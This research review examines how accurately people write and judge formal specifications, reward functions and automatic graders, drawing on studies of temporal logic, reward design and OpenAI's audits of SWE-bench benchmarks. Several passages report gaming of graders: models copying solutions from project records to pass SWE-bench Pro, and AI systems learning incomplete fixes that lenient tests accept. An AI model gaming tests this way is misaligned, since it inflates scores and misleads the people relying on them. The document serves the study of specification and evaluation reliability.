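Expertise made a large difference. In the statistical model that Vinter and colleagues fitted to the results, a self-described expert has an 82% chance of correctly answering an abstract version of the reactor question, and a novice has a 43% chance. Even the expert would probably make a mistake when checking a long specification. If the check took ten inferences this hard, and errors were independent, the expert would have a 13% chance of getting all ten right.

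Different participants often made the same mistake. In a small pilot study, every participant mistranslated the same part of a specification into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that reviewers may overlook such errors, much as Panko's inspectors tended to miss the same spreadsheet errors.

Their method includes ratings of expertise, but they do not mention ratings of confidence in individual answers. The error rates alone cannot show whether people who drew a false conclusion doubted it.

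Siu and colleagues found that students in a specification course recognised Z symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Recognising symbols is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will notice what a specification leaves open.

### People who write temporal logic

Greenman and colleagues studied how people write their intentions as formulas in linear temporal logic and how they work out what such formulas mean. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one in which participants thought aloud. Linear temporal logic has the same main operators as signal temporal logic but counts steps instead of measuring time.

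According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants did well translating formulas into English but made many errors translating English into formulas. They misunderstood "finally" and "until", and sometimes omitted or accidentally added "finally" or "globally".

Leaving out "globally" can make a specification far too weak. An author who wants a door to open eventually whenever an alarm sounds should write `G (alarm → F open)`, where G means "globally", F means "eventually" and the arrow means "if … then". Without the G, the formula checks for an alarm only at the first step, so a system satisfies it even if the alarm first sounds at step 5 and the door never opens.

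Her mistake may be hard to see because the faulty formula sounds right in English. "If the alarm sounds, the door eventually opens" could mean that this happens every time. A reader who doesn't know what the author intended might translate the formula correctly, while the author reads her intention into it.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports three more years of studies. One question was which sequences of coloured lights satisfy `F red and F green`. A sequence with red at step 1 and green at step 3 is enough, because the two lights do not have to be on together. To require both lights at once, an author would have to write `F (red and green)`.

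Both projects show that authors with some training write formulas that do not mean what they intended. The projects were designed to catalogue misconceptions, not to compare confidence with accuracy, so they do not show how sure those authors were that their formulas were correct.

### Students who wrote specifications with ChatGPT

In a small study, *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025) did ask specification writers about their confidence. They followed 16 computer science students at the University of Luxembourg, six in 2023 and ten in 2024, who had spent seven weeks learning the B-method. A B specification describes a system's possible states, the operations that change its state, and its invariants, which are properties that must be true in every state.

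The students wrote two specifications from plain English requirements and had up to two hours for each. They wrote the first without an AI assistant and could use ChatGPT for the second. After the second, they rated their confidence that it was correct on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" and said how much of that confidence was due to ChatGPT. Two instructors marked every specification from 0% to 100%.

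| | Average mark, first specification | Average mark, second specification | Range of marks, second specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (6 students) | 78% | 60% | 35% to 93% |
| 2024 (10 students) | 73% | 71% | 35% to 100% |

The average was no higher with ChatGPT in either year, but the study cannot isolate its effect because every student used it for the second task, which had different requirements from the first. The students also used assistants from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than those of 2026.

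At least 11 of the 16 second specifications (69%) lost marks. None of the six from 2023 received full marks, and at most five of the ten from 2024 could have, given that year's average and lowest mark. This is a rough estimate of how many had errors, in a broad sense of the word, since the instructors also marked matters such as the level of abstraction.

Only five of the 16 students earned at least half marks for invariants, compared with ten for operations. Writing invariants is the part of the task closest to judging completeness, because an author has to discover which properties must always be true as well as write them down.

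A missing invariant is also easy to overlook. Suppose an author specifies a sales system for a food truck and forgets to require that every dish sold is on the menu. A B specification is consistent if its invariants are true in every state. The consistency check does not cover the missing requirement, so the specification can pass and still allow sales of dishes that are not on the menu.

In a 2024 study, even students who did badly on invariants felt that ChatGPT had helped them write them. Students who attributed little of their confidence to ChatGPT tended to write better specifications. They may have been right to distrust it, or may have been stronger students who needed less help.

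That comparison concerns the source of the students' confidence and does not show whether the more confident students wrote better specifications. Even a full comparison would involve only 16 people with one rating each, far too few to establish resolution.

Of these studies, this one still comes closest to testing authors' confidence in a formal specification, because the same people wrote the specification, judged it and had it marked. But they were students describing ordinary software rather than writing an objective for an AI system, and they were asked about correctness in general, not how likely they were to have left something out.

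### The Chord protocol

Experts who publish a specification can also be wrong about it. Chord is a protocol for organising computers into a ring-shaped network without a central server. Computers may join or fail at any time, and the protocol is supposed to eventually repair the ring so that all working members can reach one another. Its designers described the rules in text and pseudocode and claimed seven invariants for them. The original paper became well known and won a 2011 award for its lasting influence.

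Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, later wrote a simple formal model of the protocol and checked it with Alloy, a tool that searches automatically for counterexamples. *It Takes a Village*, a 2025 paper on specifying network protocols, reports that the protocol was not correct under the designers' own assumptions and that none of the seven claimed invariants was true.

Zave (2015) writes in *How to Make Chord Correct* that modelling the original version of Chord and testing its claims was not difficult, but correcting the design and proving the new version correct was hard. She also notes that the tools for such checks had matured since Chord was designed, so its designers could not have checked it as easily at the time.

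One fault was that the original protocol started a network with a single computer. *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016), Zave's later paper on the corrected protocol, explains that this is not a correct starting point. It also describes problems she had not reported before, so even a careful analysis by an outsider had not found everything the first time.

Most of the seven properties would have been useful if true, which may be why they were convincing. The invariant that Zave eventually used to prove that the corrected protocol works did not resemble any of them, so the designers could have reviewed their claims many times without thinking of it.

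Alloy checked only networks up to a limited size, so it could refute the original claims but not prove the corrected protocol correct for larger networks. Zave therefore also wrote an informal proof for networks of any size. She kept the Alloy model to guard against human error in the proof, such as Bentley's failure to account for overflow in his.

Chord shows that able designers can publish false claims about their own work and that others can accept those claims for years. It is a single famous case, so it does not show how often this happens. Also, nobody recorded how likely the designers thought an error was.

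### Checking what a machine has formalized

Specification authors increasingly let a language model write formulas and check the results themselves. They must then judge whether a formula they did not write expresses what they meant. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Requirements Formalization* that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing it. Their system, ARTEMIS, instead shows the user short examples of behaviour to accept or reject.

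The main example is a requirement that an aircraft's autopilot pull up after the sensors exceed a limit. The English wording doesn't specify whether it must do so only the first time or every time. ARTEMIS can generate a formula for each interpretation, then an example that satisfies only one of them. For instance, the sensors might exceed the limit twice while the autopilot pulls up only once. A user who rejects this example has chosen "every time" without reading a formula.

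ARTEMIS picks examples that eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, whichever answer the user gives. With 16 candidates, four answers are enough, whereas comparing candidates in pairs could take 15. Mendoza and colleagues report that for requirements with more than ten candidates, the method reduced validation effort by a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier systems.

Asking fewer questions also gives the user fewer chances to make a mistake. A single wrong answer eliminates the correct formula, because the correct formula agrees with the right answer to every question. If a user misjudges 5% of examples, the chance of at least one mistake is 19% over four questions and 54% over 15.

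The larger problem arises when every candidate formula omits the same requirement. An example can separate two formulas only if one accepts it and the other rejects it. If the author never mentioned that the autopilot must stay off during landing, and no candidate includes that requirement, the candidates will all treat landings the same way and the user may never be asked about them. The user may finish the process more confident in a formula that is still incomplete.

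It is uncertain how well people answer such questions. Greenman and colleagues' participants judged single sequences more accurately than Siu and colleagues' participants judged whole specifications. This supports using examples, although the two groups differed in training and in how many answers they could choose from. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a teacher labels examples and answers questions in ordinary language. The paper leaves a study with human users, and with labels that may be wrong, to future work.

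Mathematical proofs raise the same difficulty. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates students' handwritten or typed proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They studied how 23 participants used its feedback to revise their proofs. A successful check is strong evidence that the formal version is valid, but Guo and colleagues note that users can trust it only after confirming that the system formalized what they meant.

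Suppose a student writes that the square of every real number is positive, which is false for zero, and the system translates "positive" as "at least zero". Lean would correctly accept the translated statement, and LeanSide would mark the step green. The student could then think the green mark confirmed her false claim.

LeanSide also marks every assumption green, because users may assume what they like. A proof can therefore be entirely green and still depend on an assumption that the problem does not allow. LeanSide displays its interpretation of each step in ordinary language so that students can catch such mismatches, but a student has to notice that "at least zero" is not what she wrote.

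## Evidence about authors of reward functions and automatic graders

No study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have measured how confident authors of reward functions or automatic graders are that their objectives are complete. The closest experiments measured how well people write, choose or tune reward functions, and a few also asked participants how well they thought they had done.

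### Beginners who rated their own goals and rewards

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, came closest. They showed 15 people, ten of whom had never taken an AI course, videos of a robot or a self-driving car carrying out a task. For each of three tasks, the participants wrote both a goal and a reward function meant to make the machine behave in the same way. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward function was a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase.

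Participants rated their performance on each objective from 0 to 20, as part of a standard workload questionnaire. Rani and colleagues do not say explicitly whether 20 means success, but it probably does, because the highest average rating came from a separate group who were right more than 90% of the time. That group only had to recognise which behaviour an objective would produce.

| Experiment | Correct goals | Correct rewards | Self-rating, goals | Self-rating, rewards |
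|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (15 people, three tasks) | 18% | 47% | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| First follow-up (5 people, three tasks) | 73% | 67% | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Second follow-up (15 people, one task) | 67% | 67% | 16.5 | 12.8 |

In the main experiment, 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions, yet participants rated their performance on the goals four points higher. In the first follow-up, the videos showed when a fact stopped being true. In the second, participants gave points for facts but not for actions. Participants now wrote correct goals and correct rewards about equally often, but they gave themselves about four points more for the goals. Most participants in the main experiment also found goals easier to write and more intuitive, so they may have judged their performance by how easy the writing felt.

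As with other ratings, we cannot calculate a calibration gap from these. They do not show resolution either, because Rani and colleagues do not report them separately for correct and incorrect objectives.

According to the paper's text, 75% of the wrong goals included incorrect facts and almost none left something out, though one of its tables labels all the wrong answers as incomplete. Participants often listed facts that were true only partway through the video, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. This is a reason not to assume that omissions are the main fault in every kind of objective. But each task had only six or seven facts, so there was much less to forget than in an objective for a real robot.

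Four of the 21 correct reward functions scored some other behaviour as highly as the behaviour in the video. If the participants would have rejected the other behaviour, 17 of the 45 reward functions (38%) were complete.

### Practitioners who designed a reward by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied 30 students and researchers with more training. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward over time.

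The participants designed a reward for a simple game on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The program controls a creature that should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The creature can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant chose these:

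| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The creature earns the most by staying at the water and drinking for the whole game, even though the table looks sensible, with the lowest number for the worst state and the highest for the best. It gets 0.3 for each step at the water when it is hungry but not thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the creature has only a 39% chance (0.9^9) of reaching it without becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty on the way, it has to walk back to the water and loses a point at every step.

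An author who rereads these four numbers will probably miss the fault, because it appears only when rewards add up over many steps. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions (83%) led to the right behaviour, but only 14 (47%) did when the food and water were as far apart as possible. So 16 participants (53%) had failed to specify the task, and at least 11 of them had written reward functions that worked in the easier layouts.

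Participants had to train at least three programs with their rewards before submitting a reward function, but each training run used only one random layout. The food and water are in opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible layouts, so a participant who trained only three programs had a 30% chance of never seeing one of those layouts.

Measuring overconfidence requires comparing the 53% failure rate with how confident participants were. A participant who thought her reward function had an even chance of failing in some layout would have been about right. Booth and colleagues had participants think aloud and asked them five questions at the end, but they report no confidence ratings. Submitting a reward function was not a sign of confidence either, because everyone had to submit their best attempt five minutes before the hour was up.

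Some participants may also have misjudged which of their own rewards was best. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of these algorithms, but submitted one that scored about 1,000. But participants chose their own algorithm and settings, and a reward that did badly in the researchers' test may have done well with those.

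*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote rewards for a robot navigating a grid. The researchers measured how long this took and how good the results were, but they asked participants for their opinions only on the speed and ease of the process.

### Rewards in published research on driving

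Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions. Of the ten papers they focused on, only one thoroughly described the reward function and related settings, such as when a drive ends. They had to get the details of the other nine from the researchers. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the program learned to drive acceptably.

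These findings concern how the researchers worked and what they wrote down, not how confident they were. A team may have thought carefully about a setting and still left it out of the paper because they believed nobody needed it.

A reward function for driving can rank every outcome correctly and still encourage dangerous driving. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten earns 4 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), which is more than a parked car earns. Staying parked earns more only if the car would crash on more than one drive in six. A designer who checks only that a crash scores lowest and a safe drive highest will miss this problem.

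### Choosing and tuning rewards

In the same paper, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether an agreement score could help people choose a reward. An expert first ranks examples of behaviour from best to worst. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of examples that the reward and the expert put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the driving example, a person would probably rather leave the car parked than risk a crash. The four options make six pairs, and the reward gets only this one wrong, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

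Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for a version of the hunger and thirst game. They picked the reward that trained a better program 65% of the time without the score and at least 93% of the time with it. Without the score, six of the 11 did no better than guessing.

In this experiment, participants did rate their confidence in their choices, from 1 to 7, after each condition. But they had not written the rewards they were judging, and a single rating for a whole set of choices cannot show whether they were more confident in the correct choices than in the wrong ones.

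In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. They adjusted eight weights, which determined how much each part of the landing counted, until they were satisfied.

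Six of the participants saw the agreement score and five did not. Programs trained with those five participants' rewards touched down on the landing pad in 20% of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. These two figures are possible only if one of the five had stopped at a reward that worked almost every time and the other four had stopped at rewards that almost never worked.

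This looks like overestimation, but the participants' satisfaction is ambiguous evidence of it. They had changed their weights 50 times on average, so some may just have wanted to stop. They also could not train a program during the session. They could only check whether their weights gave more reward to the landings that the expert preferred, and they may have been right that the weights fitted the clips.

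The participants who saw the score did better, with an average success rate of 63%, although the evidence for a difference is weak with so few people (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). They also rated themselves as more successful. Unlike in Rani and colleagues' experiment with beginners, the group that thought it had done better was right. The score may explain this, since it showed people how well their weights matched the expert's choices.

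### Graders that experts had checked

OpenAI has published audits of two sets of automatic graders for coding tasks. The first set is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI model can fix problems from open-source projects. The grader for each problem consists of tests that accompanied the original fix. A model sees a description of the problem but not the tests, and its solution has to pass all of them.

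OpenAI knew that an earlier version of the benchmark contained bad problems, so it had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers judging each one independently. In August 2024 it published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty graders had survived this review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%).

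The 82 problems show only that the error rate for the whole set of 500 is at least about 16%. The auditors deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, and a model can fail because a test rejects correct solutions. They also knew where the model had struggled, a hint that the original reviewers lacked.

In one problem, the model has to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it reads a particular kind of annotation. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Whoever wrote the tests already had a fix containing that function, and the name probably didn't seem like an extra requirement. In another problem, the tests check for three bugs but the description mentions only one.

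Most of these graders are too strict. OpenAI's way of choosing problems was unlikely to reveal incomplete graders, which accept work they should reject, because models usually pass tests that are too lenient. The other 362 problems could contain many such tests that nobody has looked for.

The second audit does include lenient tests. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the whole set), and software engineers judged 249 to be (34.1%).

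For 9.4% of the 731 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This is the best figure in either audit for how often graders are incomplete, but it may be too low because neither the engineers nor the agents examined more closely the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the whole set (80.3 + 27.4 − 100). They may have benefited from lenient tests, or guessed or remembered what an overly strict test required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records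 of past changes. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so copied solutions could pass.

### What a release says about belief

The audits show that experts can approve many faulty graders, but provide little evidence of how confident those experts were. People often release work they expect to contain errors. OpenAI wrote that SWE-bench Pro was "not perfect" while recommending it, and may have thought only that it was better than the alternative.

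Asking the publisher of 500 problems how many it expected to be faulty would have been more useful than asking for the chance of at least one error, which a sensible publisher would have called close to certain. Neither audit reports how many faulty problems OpenAI had expected. OpenAI would probably not have recommended SWE-bench Pro if it had expected 30% of the tasks to be broken, so it seems to have overestimated the benchmark's quality by an unknown amount.

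OpenAI did not write the tests either. Contributors to the software projects wrote them to check particular changes, long before anyone used them to grade AI models. Those contributors may have been right that the tests were good enough for that purpose. So in these audits, OpenAI and its reviewers are more like the people who judged other people's temporal logic than like authors checking their own work.

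### Whether the spreadsheet findings apply to AI objectives

Several conditions that seem to make spreadsheet authors overconfident also apply to people who write AI objectives. An omission is as invisible in a reward function as in a spreadsheet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a designer may make sure her reward leads to the right behaviour in the situations she has thought of, but the same reward can lead to behaviour she does not want in a new situation, such as a different type of terrain. A designer who has thought only about paths and lawns will see nothing in her reward function to show that she left out ponds.

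Authors of AI objectives also tend to read their work with their own intentions in mind and may learn of mistakes late. The audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after its release. OpenAI began to question the benchmark when models' scores stopped rising quickly. Lenient tests would have raised the scores, giving OpenAI less reason to investigate.

But reward designers get feedback that spreadsheet authors lack. Training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so it can reveal a gap in the reward that the designer would never have thought of. For example, a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a flag, but not for bringing it home, can watch the trained robot stop at the flag.

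Designers also expect to revise their rewards, so they need not believe that the current version is complete. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In the researchers' experiment, 28 of the 30 participants tried at least two rewards, and half explicitly pointed out a mistake before changing one.

Some researchers go further and assume that the written reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an AI system should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not an exact statement of it, and act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered. People who work on such methods know the problem well and may be better calibrated than Panko's students. However, knowing that others often fail may not be enough to prevent overconfidence, since it was not enough for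 most of the students Panko debriefed.

Training therefore weakens the comparison with spreadsheets, but only if the designer sees the behaviour that matters during training, before anyone relies on the system. A robot that stops at the flag does so in every run, so the designer will probably notice and correct the reward. Someone who expects the finished reward to have no such obvious gaps may well be right.

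Other gaps appear only in conditions the designer did not test, as when Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards that failed in the hardest layouts. Choosing difficult tests on purpose does not solve this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that looks for situations likely to expose faults in a reward, and reports tests of it with simulated designers. A simple measure of difficulty rated some of the most useful situations as easy. In one, an autonomous car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. A designer who tests crowded roads first might never see this, and each successful run could make her more confident in the reward.

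A lenient grader can hide problems even during training. If an AI system learns to write incomplete fixes that pass the tests, its score goes up, and an author who looks only at the score will think training is going well. She has to examine the solutions to find the problem. The agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues tested has a similar limit, because it depends on the examples that the expert has ranked. They warn that it may miss faults in behaviour that the ranked examples don't cover.

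AI models can help search for gaps, and OpenAI argues that they have made faulty graders easier to detect. But in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agents and researcher flagged tests that covered too little in 4.1% of the tasks, while the engineers flagged them in 9.4%. Both reviews came after developers had begun to report scores on the benchmark. OpenAI uses such scores in decisions about safety and deployment, so some corrections may come too late to inform those decisions.
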